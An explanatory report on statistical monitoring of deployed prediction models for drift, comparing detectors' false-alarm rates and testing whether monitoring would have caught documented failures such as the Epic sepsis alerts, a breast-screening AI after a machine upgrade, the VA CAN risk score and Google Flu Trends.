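The half-point rise in men gives 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. They average this over the categories, weighting by q, and suggest 0.1 as the point where a change becomes practically significant. On the invented ward, the fall in fevers from 30% to 21.6% gives 0.18, which is above that limit, although its PSI was in the "little change" range. They also describe a simpler rule that flags a feature if any category's share has changed by more than a chosen fraction of its old value. A bank can set a smaller fraction for models that put more money at risk. However, small categories will trigger the rule more easily.

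An estimated effect size still has sampling error, so it needs a margin of error. Suppose a team decides that a change of up to 3 percentage points in the share of men doesn't matter. With 100,000 customers, an observed 50.5% means the true share is between 50.2% and 50.8%, so the team can rule out a change that matters. With 200 customers, the same 50.5% is compatible with anything from 44% to 57%, so the team can't rule one out. Yet a significance test would raise an alarm in the first case and not in the second. Ba recommends never reporting an alarm without the estimated size of the change and its margin of error. Both should also be reported when there is no alarm.

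None of these effect sizes measures harm, so a limit on the data is only a stand-in for a limit on performance.

### False-alarm rates in practice

A test's real false-alarm rate can be far from its nominal significance level. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, tried five tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. They altered an artificial outcome column in some stretches of the data but not others. Three of the tests, including KS tests on each column, raised an alarm for 98% to 100% of the stretches, altered or not, so an alarm from any of these three barely changes the odds that a stretch was altered.

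The KS tests failed because of identifier columns. The researchers had drawn the reference sample differently from the current samples, so the identifiers differed even when nothing else did. That difference was about three times as large as the real change in the outcome column.

The best test was a fast approximation to maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The researchers set its alarm threshold using stretches of Trendyol's data without added drift. It detected 80% of strongly altered stretches, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. If the chance of harm were 1% before an alarm, the alarm would raise it to 20%. When the researchers altered less than 0.6% of the outcomes, the test detected nothing.

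The 3.2% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate. In most scenarios it came from one false alarm in 29 unaltered stretches, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 17%. As the rate rises across that range, the chance of harm after an alarm falls from 57% to 5%. A team that wants to know what its alarms mean therefore needs hundreds of checks on data without harmful shifts.

Monitors that use outcomes can also raise false alarms and miss real changes. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, compared established detectors that follow a model's errors, using ten artificial streams of each type, each with 20,000 cases. At its default settings, a detector called DDM, which reacts when the error rate climbs well above its lowest level so far, raised an alarm on 80% of streams in which nothing changed. Oda then tried to adjust each detector so that it gave no false alarms on unchanged streams. DDM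 and a variant called EDDM still gave false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of the CUSUM chart, gave none once adjusted, but it then missed every mild change in P(Y|X). ADWIN, which compares older and newer cases in an adjustable window, missed 60% of those changes.

The mild change was still worth detecting, since retraining after it raised accuracy from 87% to 92%. However, no false alarms in 20,000 cases is a strict standard. A ward with 1,000 patients a month would take 20 months to see that many cases, so DDM's 80% chance of a false alarm would work out at roughly one a year, which many hospitals could tolerate.

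Oda's monitor trains one classifier to tell old cases from new ones by their inputs and another that also uses the outcomes. If the outcomes help tell the cases apart, P(Y|X) has changed. The monitor made no mistakes in the main benchmark, but zero false alarms in 40 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 9%, and Oda also designed the benchmark.

### How to score alarms

DDM appears to raise alarms too readily in Oda's benchmark, but Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, list it among the detectors that limit false alarms well. Their study suggests that such results may conflict because DDM's performance depends on the model whose errors it follows. On one artificial stream, DDM averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms when it followed one simple model, and 1,408 when it followed another. By a common overall score, it was the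 best of three detectors with the first model and the worst with the second.

Iovine and colleagues propose fixed rules for scoring. The first alarm within a set window after a change is a true detection, later alarms in the same window are repeats that don't count against the detector, and any alarm outside a window is false. Their overall score is

share of changes detected × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − average delay / window length)

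A detector that finds 8 of 10 changes, raises 2 false alarms and takes 30% of the window on average to detect a change scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.45. In a test of ten detectors on 16 datasets, none was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes and was among the fastest, but it raised more false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM were more reliable but slower.

The middle term depends on how often changes occur, so a value measured on a benchmark doesn't apply to a hospital. If harmful shifts started in one week in ten, 64% of the alarms from this section's weekly test would be correct, but only 14% would be if they started in one week in a hundred. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem by choosing each detector's settings on datasets other than the one used for testing. A hospital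 with no record of its own failures is in a similar position.

Better detection doesn't always produce better models either. In Vaquet and Hinder's experiments, each alarm reset the model. An earlier first alarm went with fewer errors in 23 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, and with more in three. But more correct alarms for the same change went with more errors in 12 of the 29 combinations they could test, and with fewer in two. Here they counted any alarm within 200 cases of the change, before or after it, as correct. That window covers two-fifths of each 1,000-case stream, so some of the "correct" alarms were probably right by chance.

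### Checking an alarm before acting on it

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) turns the advice to check before retraining into a decision rule. If a detector flags a change but labels are scarce, or the model's performance hasn't dropped past a set limit, the system alerts staff instead of retraining. It then monitors the model more closely for a while, and retrains if enough labels arrive while the change is still flagged and the model's performance has dropped.

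A second test is most useful if it errs for different reasons than the first. Repeating a label-free test after a harmless shift will probably produce another alarm, whereas checking outcomes can show that performance hasn't dropped. Suppose staff label about 150 recent cases for a model that used to be 84% accurate. That gives roughly 80% power to detect a fall to 76%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If this check also raises an alarm, the chance of harm rises from 14% to 72%; otherwise it drops to 3%.

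## Would monitoring have caught the sepsis model that over-alerted in 2020?

The sepsis model that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off in April 2020 is a useful test case because researchers have published weekly figures from before and after the failure. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released the model, called the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a form of logistic regression that scores every inpatient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Epic suggests an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6.

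The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Karandeep Singh, who headed its clinical AI committee, explains in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had reported alerts "at levels that felt untenable".

Wong and colleagues later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, counting at most one alert per patient per day. They lined up the hospitals by the week of each one's first COVID-19 case. From three weeks before that week to three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, mainly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, but the number of alerts rose by 43%.

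### A control chart of the weekly figures

The table compares the weeks after the first case with the eight weeks before it. The alarm limits are three standard deviations from the average of those eight weeks.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight earlier weeks | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0% |
| Day 0 (first case) | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
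| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| Day 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |
| Alarm limit | below 9,854 | above 1,047 | above 10.3% |

A chart of the share of patients with an alert crosses its limit in the week from day 7 to day 13, so the alarm would have sounded one to two weeks before Michigan's pause.

A chart of the number of alerts does much worse. The week of day 14 falls five alerts short of the limit, so the alarm comes only with the week of day 21. That week's figures would have been complete on about the last possible day for the pause. Dividing by eight instead of seven when calculating the standard deviation would lower the limit to 1,039 and trigger the alarm a week earlier. A CUSUM chart with common settings wouldn't have helped, because the number of alerts hardly changed before day 14.

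The number of alerts was slow to rise because hospitals had fewer patients, which at first offset each remaining patient's higher chance of triggering an alert. The share of patients triggering alerts is also closer to what a nurse experiences. If a nurse looks after the same number of patients, she gets twice as many alerts per shift when the share doubles.

### Would the alarm really have come that early?

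The lead time of one to two weeks is measured to the pause, but the nurses must have noticed the problem before then. Nobody has published the date of their first complaint, so monitoring's lead over the nurses could be much shorter.

The figures also pool 24 hospitals, which smooths out chance variation. At a single hospital with 500 inpatients that followed the pooled figures, chance alone would move the weekly share of patients with an alert by about half a percentage point. Adding this to the variation in the pooled data raises the limit to about 11%, so the 10.6% in the week of day 7 would no longer trigger an alarm. The next week's 15.2% would trigger one, but by then the pause was at most a week away. Wong and colleagues also found that the share changed less consistently at smaller hospitals.

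Eight weeks is also a short baseline. A three-sigma limit gives a false alarm about once in 740 weeks if the baseline is long, but about once in 80 weeks if it is only eight weeks, because the average and standard deviation are then uncertain. The lack of alarms during the baseline is not evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because none of eight values can lie more than 2.5 standard deviations from their own average.

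The usual textbook limit for a proportion would have been too low here. It is calculated as if every patient on every day were an independent draw, which puts it at about 9.4%, and three of the eight baseline weeks were above that. The real variation was about four times what the formula gives, because patients who stay for several days tend to trigger alerts repeatedly and the mix of patients varies from week to week.

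The main reason to doubt that monitoring would have caught the problem is that the chart was chosen after the event. A hospital that had decided in 2019 to track the number of alerts, a sensible choice, would probably have noticed the problem no sooner than its nurses did.

### What the alarm would not have shown

In the week of day 7 there were slightly fewer alerts than usual. The share of patients with alerts rose only because there were about 1,600 fewer patients. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the usual 921 alerts among the remaining 8,593 patients would give a share of 10.7%, slightly more than the actual figure. So the first alarm may have detected only cancelled operations, rather than an early sign of the flood of alerts that followed.

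Cancelled operations can't fully explain the later rise. By the same calculation, they could have raised the share to at most 13.9% in the week of day 21, but it reached 20.5%. The remaining patients, including the new ones with COVID-19, must have been getting higher scores. They may have been sicker, or the model may have overestimated their risk.

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts "spurious" and blame the changed link between fever and bacterial sepsis, but they give no figures on accuracy. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy either, and they accept that sicker patients could explain the higher share. They cite a finding that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Many of the high scores may therefore have belonged to patients in real danger,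 whether or not they had bacterial sepsis. Singh co-wrote both papers, which offer different explanations.

Later research doesn't settle the matter. Kamran and colleagues cite a study which found that the model ranked patients about equally well with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. That counts against the idea that COVID-19 ruined the model's ranking. The same study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, and according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The model might therefore get worse at a hospital left with only its sickest patients, although a comparison between hospitals is weak evidence about one hospital over time.

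There is strong evidence that the alerts became a heavier burden, but only weak evidence that they became less accurate. A review of patient records could have tested accuracy directly. Before the pandemic, about 12% of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis. If that share had fallen to 6%, a review of 200 flagged patients would have detected the drop about 85% of the time. But confirming sepsis takes days to weeks, so the result might not have arrived before the pause.

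The hospital could justify pausing the alerts without that answer. As Wong and colleagues point out, even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time, and many hospitals had built their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis. Pausing also does less harm if the model wasn't helping much.

### A failure that was there from the start

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published by a Michigan team in 2021, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, which is only slightly better than the 82% that would have been missed by flagging 18% of stays at random.

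The model was also supposed to find patients whom doctors had overlooked. It flagged 183 septic patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

No drift monitor could have detected this failure, because drift monitors detect change, and a hospital that took its reference data from 2019 would have been comparing one period of poor performance with another. Even a control chart of the AUROC, with every outcome confirmed, would have stayed within its limits at around 0.63. During the 2020 surge, such a chart would have shown only whether the model's already weak performance had worsened.

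Comparing the model with a fixed standard would have worked better. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. About eight patients a day developed sepsis during the Michigan study, so the hospital could have collected 100 cases in under two weeks. With 100 cases, an AUROC near 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.03, and the gap between 0.63 and 0.76 is more than four times that. Allowing for time to confirm the cases, the hospital could have detected the gap within about a month. Finlayson and colleagues recommend doing this kind of check before deployment, by running the model on local patients without showing its scores to clinicians.

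Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a low threshold in a "hypothetical" configuration and hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

The point about the threshold is weak. Michigan used a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range. A higher one would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than 67% of cases, and changing the threshold doesn't affect the AUROC. The point about tuning is stronger, since a model fitted to local data might have ranked patients better. The 183 patients are a real benefit, but whether they justify nearly 7,000 flagged stays depends on how much work each alert creates.

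### Scores that followed the doctors' suspicions

Comparing the model's performance with Epic's figures would have revealed the problem only if the hospital had excluded predictions made after doctors had already acted on a suspicion of sepsis. Doctors often suspect sepsis, order tests and start treatment before a patient meets the formal criteria. The model's inputs include antibiotics, so its score can rise because a doctor has already prescribed them.

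Kamran and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 77,582 stays at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to one of three cut-off times. The last was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
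|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that a doctor suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than any other patient. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably encode, "perhaps unintentionally", clinicians' suspicion that a patient has sepsis.

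The first row matters most for monitoring. A hospital that compared every score with the patient's outcome would have found an AUROC of 0.87, above the range Epic had reported. Its dashboard would have shown excellent performance every month, although most of that performance came from scores produced after doctors had already recognised the sepsis.

The AUROC of 0.47 probably makes Epic's model look worse than it was. The analysis used each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis typically had more chances to get a high one. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours, which leaves time for about 15 scores, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and could receive more than 250. Early predictions are also based on less data. To account for these effects, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores,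 demographics and past visits, with no information on doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they left out the later predictions, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. So perhaps three-fifths of the drop for Epic's model would have happened to any model, and the rest suggests that Epic's model depended on doctors' actions.

Timing was also a problem outside Michigan. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied two county emergency departments in Texas and found that the median time from alert to sepsis onset was 0 minutes.

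Responding to the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the same model with different workflows had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). A randomised study at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, gives this some support. Emergency patients there received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the warnings. However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study elsewhere that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

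These findings are consistent with the poor AUROC, because an alert may still speed up the next step for a patient whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, especially in a busy emergency department. A hospital would want to know whether the model adds information, which the AUROC measures, and whether the alerts change care, which a trial measures. A drift monitor doesn't measure either of these.

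### Which definition of sepsis?

A monitor that uses outcomes also needs a stable definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested a locally trained model on 198,494 patient encounters and found that its performance varied substantially between three common definitions (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). If a hospital changed its definition, a control chart could raise an alarm even if neither the patients nor the model had changed.

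Billing codes are especially unstable. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues report in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* that recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, when the US Medicare programme introduced new codes and payment categories for sepsis. Recorded mortality among these patients fell. Singh gives two reasons why Epic's AUROC was higher than Michigan's. Epic had used billing codes to define sepsis when it developed the first version of its model, and it dated the onset of sepsis to the moment when a clinician intervened.

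Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The main weakness of the first version therefore seems to have been fixable.

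The study may have overstated the model's accuracy, because it counted a case as sepsis only if the patient had a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. This effect was probably small, since the rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

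### Applying the four conditions

The table applies the four conditions for catching a failure in time to the surge in alerts and to the model's original weakness.

| | Surge in alerts, 2020 | Weak predictions from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Did the signal exist? | Yes, in the alert records | Yes, but someone had to confirm cases and date the doctors' first orders |
| Would a fixed rule have fired in time? | Perhaps for the share of patients with an alert, probably not for the number of alerts | No for a drift monitor; yes for a comparison of early predictions with Epic's figures |
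| Would the alarm have stood out? | Doubtful | Yes |
| Could someone have acted? | Yes | Yes |

The third condition is the hardest for the surge to meet. A chart of the number of inpatients would have raised an alarm in the week of day 0, before any chart of alerts, but it would have shown only that the hospital was emptier, which staff already knew. Many other charts would presumably have raised alarms in the same few weeks. Staff could easily have attributed one more alarm, about a share that had risen from 9.0% to 10.6%, to cancelled surgery, and at that point they might well have been right.

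The nurses' complaints were more useful than such an alarm because they described the harm itself: more alerts than staff could handle. The hospital also had a committee that could switch the alerts off. Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to make it easy for clinicians to report concerns and to tell those clinicians what happened as a result. A chart could have supported the nurses' complaints by showing how much the alerts had increased, and it could have prompted the committee to ask the nurses sooner.

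The obstacle to catching the model's original weakness was that nobody published an independent test of the model at Michigan until 2021, although the data were in the hospital's records by late 2019. After the pause, Michigan resumed alerts from the first version before changing to the second, for which the study's data begin in November 2024. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

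## Would monitoring have caught other documented failures?

In the sepsis case, it is unclear whether the alerts had become less accurate or the patients sicker. Three other failures are more clearly documented. An upgrade to mammography machines disrupted an AI that reads breast scans, a risk score for US veterans began to predict too many bad outcomes, and Google's flu estimates stayed too high for two years.

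### A breast-screening AI and a software upgrade

Mia, a commercial AI from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, scores a woman's mammograms from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling her for more tests if the score reaches a threshold. Researchers in Aberdeen later ran it on 55,916 routine screens that NHS Grampian, the local health service, had carried out between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia was not in live use during those years, so its scores affected nobody's care.

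In the test, the AI would have recalled 48% of the women at the threshold the company had set in advance, while the service had actually recalled 5%. The AI ranked the scans very well (its AUROC was 0.95), so the problem was the threshold. The company had calibrated the AI on an older machine from the same manufacturer but had never evaluated it on this model.

The second problem appeared after the company had calculated a new threshold from local data. The AI's monthly recall rate jumped from 8–13% to 24–39%, at a different time on each of four machines. The researchers checked the information stored with each image and found that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Nobody had changed the AI. The human readers coped well with the new images, and the first reader's sensitivity and specificity were both slightly higher after the upgrade.

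Using one threshold for each software version reduced the recall rate to 13.0%. At that level, the AI would have flagged 277 of 303 cancers found at screening, compared with 261 for the first human reader. It would also have flagged 47 of 138 cancers that were found only between screening rounds. But 13.0% is above the UK's limit of 9% for screening with two readers.

The upgrade caused a covariate shift, because the images changed while the women and their cancers presumably stayed much the same. The AI had not been calibrated for the new images, so a given score no longer meant the same risk. If the AI had flagged every cancer that screening found, and its recall rates had been at the midpoints of their ranges, about 8% of the women it recalled before the upgrade would have had cancer, compared with about 2% afterwards.

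### How many scans would a chart have needed?

If the AI had been live, a chart of its recall rate on each machine would have detected the upgrade quickly. At the pre-upgrade recall rate of 11%, a batch of 100 scans would have 11 recalls on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so a three-sigma chart raises an alarm at 21 or more. At the post-upgrade rate of 31%, the first full batch after the upgrade would trigger the alarm about 99% of the time. Even at 24%, the lowest monthly rate after the upgrade, the chance would be nearly 80%. A CUSUM chart that updated after every scan, with a similar rate of false alarms, would need about 50 scans on average to detect the change to 31%.

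One machine took roughly 90 scans a week, so the alarm would have come after a week or so, with about 20 women flagged who would not have been flagged before. Each machine would give about one false alarm every eight years. A single weekly chart for the whole service would be slower, taking two weeks on average to detect the change, because upgrading only one of four machines would raise the overall rate from 11% to about 16%. It also wouldn't show which machine was responsible.

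The human readers' recall rate barely changed on the same scans, which helps to rule out the possibility that recalls rose because more women had cancer. This comparison needs no biopsies and would be available within days. The image files contained an even earlier signal, because the software version changed with the first scan after each upgrade. Staff could use that change as a prompt to check the next 100 scans closely, although it isn't evidence of harm.

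A drift monitor would have missed the first problem because the threshold was wrong from the start, just as the sepsis model's predictions were always weak. But checking the recall rate against a fixed standard would have exposed the problem almost at once. At a recall rate below 9%, the first 50 scans should produce no more than four or five recalls, and this AI would have produced about 24.

### Breast-screening AI in live use

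The upgrade problem influenced the next evaluation in Aberdeen. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same service used a newer version of Mia on current patients between February and October 2023. Two humans read every scan as usual. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI recommended recall, senior readers looked again. The AI prompted 1,345 such reviews among 10,889 women, which led to 55 recalls and 11 additional cancer diagnoses.

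The service paused all changes to its mammography machines during the study because the earlier work had shown what an upgrade could do. Such a pause prevents the failure but is hard to keep up for years. The company also advised recalibrating the AI before the study began. Governance constraints and a lack of time made this impossible, so the team used thresholds derived from the older data.

The AI then recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the retrospective test. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or a change in the machines' software before the study may explain the gap. Chance differences between the women could explain only about 0.7 points of it. The AI was also a newer version, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap.

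Tripling the recall rate would have done limited harm in this workflow, adding roughly 2,700 reviews over seven months. Reviews averaged about half a minute, so each senior reader on the panel would have spent about 22 extra hours. In a workflow where the AI replaces the second reader, the same increase would send far more cases to arbitration.

A different fault affected more women. The AI never received the scans of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, because of an error in an old IT system that ended a session after 30 minutes of inactivity. A daily count of scans without an AI result would detect this, but no chart of the AI's scores would, since the scans that did arrive were normal.

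Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) also provide direct evidence that a chart of recall rates can work with a rule fixed in advance. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, they ran Google's mammography AI on current patients at 12 London sites, without showing its results to the people making decisions. They had set its thresholds with data from about 2016. Their rule was that the AI's recall rate should not exceed the first human reader's by more than 2 percentage points.

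After about two weeks they reviewed the recall rates, because cancer outcomes were not yet available:

| | AI at first | First reader | AI after new threshold | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The AI broke the rule by a wide margin at both services. After the team changed the thresholds, service 1 barely met the target and service 2 still missed it. The AI had read 3,678 scans before the change. About 400 at each service would probably have revealed the problem, so an automatic chart could have detected it sooner than the planned review.

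Smaller changes would be harder to detect. Kelly and colleagues report that both the AI's and the human readers' results varied widely from week to week. In their older data, the AI recalled 6.3% of women scanned on one machine model and 10.9% of those scanned on its successor, the model used in Aberdeen. A rise of that size would take several hundred scans to detect reliably.

A change of machine can also make an AI flag too few women, which overworked staff are less likely to complain about. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested another commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. With one threshold for all machines, it flagged 23.5% of scans from a Siemens model and 5.0% from a Philips model. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machine, but only 2 of 62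 on the Siemens one. If a clinic switched from Siemens to Philips, a chart with a lower limit as well as an upper one would almost always raise an alarm within 100 scans.

Repair takes longer than detection. A team can lower the recall rate immediately by raising the threshold, but it needs new cancer cases to check that the AI still finds cancers. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 10 points takes about 35 cancers. Screening finds about eight per 1,000 women, so collecting that many takes more than 4,000 scans, almost a year's work for one machine. For this reason, the Aberdeen researchers had to give the company 35 extra cancer cases from after the upgrade. In the meantime, a clinic could go back to human readers for the affected machine.

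### A risk score for US veterans

The second case is the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses across the country to predict whether a veteran will go to hospital or die within 90 days. The score helps staff choose whom to support, and several VA offices use it to measure the quality of care. Version 2.5, a logistic regression built on records from 2016, came into use in January 2019.

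In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied this version to the roughly 5.5 million people in VA primary care each December from 2016 to 2020, then checked what had happened to each person by the following March. Only the December 2019 and December 2020 scores date from when the model was live, so the first three years are a reconstruction.

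The VA turns each forecast into a percentile, and the study counted veterans in roughly the top tenth as high-risk. The table combines the published figures and adds the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) calculated from them.

| Scores from December | Veterans with the outcome | Average forecast | O:E | High-risk veterans with the outcome | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 3.7% | 1.02 | 18.3% | 48% | 89.9% |
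| 2017 | 3.88% | 3.8% | 1.02 | 18.7% | 48% | 89.9% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 3.9% | 1.00 | 18.4% | 47% | 89.8% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 3.9% | 0.80 | 15.7% | 50% | 90.0% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 3.7% | 0.80 | 14.3% | 48% | 89.9% |

Over the whole period, the share of high-risk veterans who had the outcome fell by 4 percentage points. Kolla and colleagues estimated that false positives increased by 18,288, about 3% of the high-risk group.

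This drop was sudden, after two years with no significant change. The study compares 2016 with 2018 and 2019 with 2020, so neither comparison covers the largest one-year fall, between 2018 and 2019. The researchers emphasise the pandemic, but it can explain only part of that fall. The 90-day follow-up for a December 2019 score ended in March 2020. Even if every hospital admission and death had stopped in mid-March, the number of outcomes would have fallen by at most a fifth, which is how much it actually fell. Something else was probably involved, such as a change in how the VA recorded admissions or where veterans went for care.

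### What kind of shift was it?

The drop between 2018 and 2019 looks like label shift. If the odds of the outcome fell by about a fifth for everyone, the rate would fall from 18.4% to about 15.3% among high-risk veterans and from 2.3% to about 1.8% among the rest. The actual figures were 15.7% and 1.7%. The model still ranked people as well as before, and the high-risk group still included about half of the veterans who later had the outcome.

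Outcomes fell by 24% among veterans outside the high-risk group and by only 15% within it. This is the opposite of what would happen if the score had caused the drop by helping staff keep high-risk veterans out of hospital. The timing does fit that explanation, because the version went live in January 2019.

Between 2019 and 2020, by contrast, outcomes fell by 9% in the high-risk group and hardly at all among the rest, so the model had become slightly worse at ranking veterans by risk. The inputs also changed most in that year, as veterans had fewer blood tests, fewer visits in person and more by telephone or video. The pandemic is a natural explanation for these changes. Over the full period, 19 inputs changed noticeably.

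An input monitor would therefore have given its strongest alarm in 2020, the wrong year, since the average forecast was no further from reality then than in 2019. When the researchers rebuilt the model without the inputs that had changed, performance declined just as much, as would be expected if the main cause was a lower frequency of outcomes.

### Would yearly outcomes have been enough?

Yearly outcomes would have shown the drop clearly if someone had tracked the right measure. Accuracy and AUROC would not have shown it, because accuracy in 2020 was within a tenth of a point of its 2016 value and the AUROC stayed stable. A chart of alerts would not have shown it either, because the high-risk group is always about a tenth of the veterans.

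The O:E ratio fell from 1.00 to 0.80. An alarm set to go off outside the range 0.9 to 1.1 would not have done so in the first three years. It would have gone off in spring 2020, as soon as outcomes for the December 2019 scores were complete. The VA calculates scores every week, so a monthly check might have set off the alarm earlier, depending on when in 2019 the change began.

With 5.5 million people, the limit has to be based on the size of the change rather than its statistical significance, because even the slight rise from 3.76% to 3.88% between the first two years is about ten standard errors. The real drop was large enough that a three-sigma chart following about 4,000 high-risk veterans, under 1% of the group, would have detected it about 90% of the time.

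An alarm in spring 2020 might still have achieved little. The pandemic would have seemed an obvious explanation, though it was mostly the wrong one, and staff would have had more urgent work. Recalibration, the usual repair, would also have left the same tenth of veterans on the high-risk list, because it lowers the forecasts without changing their order.

The VA could have changed how it used the list. One quality measure is the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit. Among the high-risk veterans who had such a visit, the share who neither went to hospital nor died within the 90 days rose from 61% for the 2018 scores to 69% for the 2020 scores. Anyone comparing the measure between years would need to know that the group had changed. The list still worked almost as well as before for choosing whom to support first.

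Kolla and colleagues analysed the records between January 2023 and December 2024. They published their analysis in August 2025, more than five years after the outcomes that revealed the drop.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate what share of US doctor visits were for flu-like illness. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, its estimates were available one to two weeks before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each estimate could therefore be checked against the official figure within about two weeks, which is sooner than for most medical models.

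Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points and used 45 of the best matches. With so many candidates, some terms were bound to match by coincidence. They removed some obvious ones, such as searches about high school basketball, which has its season in winter, as flu does. But the model still relied partly on signs of winter rather than flu.

In spring 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1, spread outside the usual season, and Google's model missed the first wave. The error was visible in this case, and it led Google to release a revised model in September 2009. The revised model used data from the start of the pandemic and estimated the second wave better.

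The second failure lasted much longer. Between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They exceeded the official figures by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season and were at one point more than double them in the next season, when their peak also came three weeks late. The journal Nature reported the problem in February 2013, and Google announced changes to the model in October.

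### When would a rule have fired?

A simple alarm could have been based on how often the estimate was too high. Even if all eight exceptions had come at the beginning, at least 22 of the first 30 estimates would have been too high. That would happen less than 1% of the time if errors in each direction were equally likely and independent. With two weeks allowed for the official figures to arrive, the alarm would have come by the end of March 2012, almost a year before the report in Nature.

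That calculation is too favourable. An error in one week tended to persist into the next, so long runs in one direction would occur by chance more often than the calculation assumes. The starting date of the run is also known only in hindsight. But the errors were also large, so a rule based on size, such as an average error above 25% over eight weeks, would probably have triggered an alert during the 2011–12 season too.

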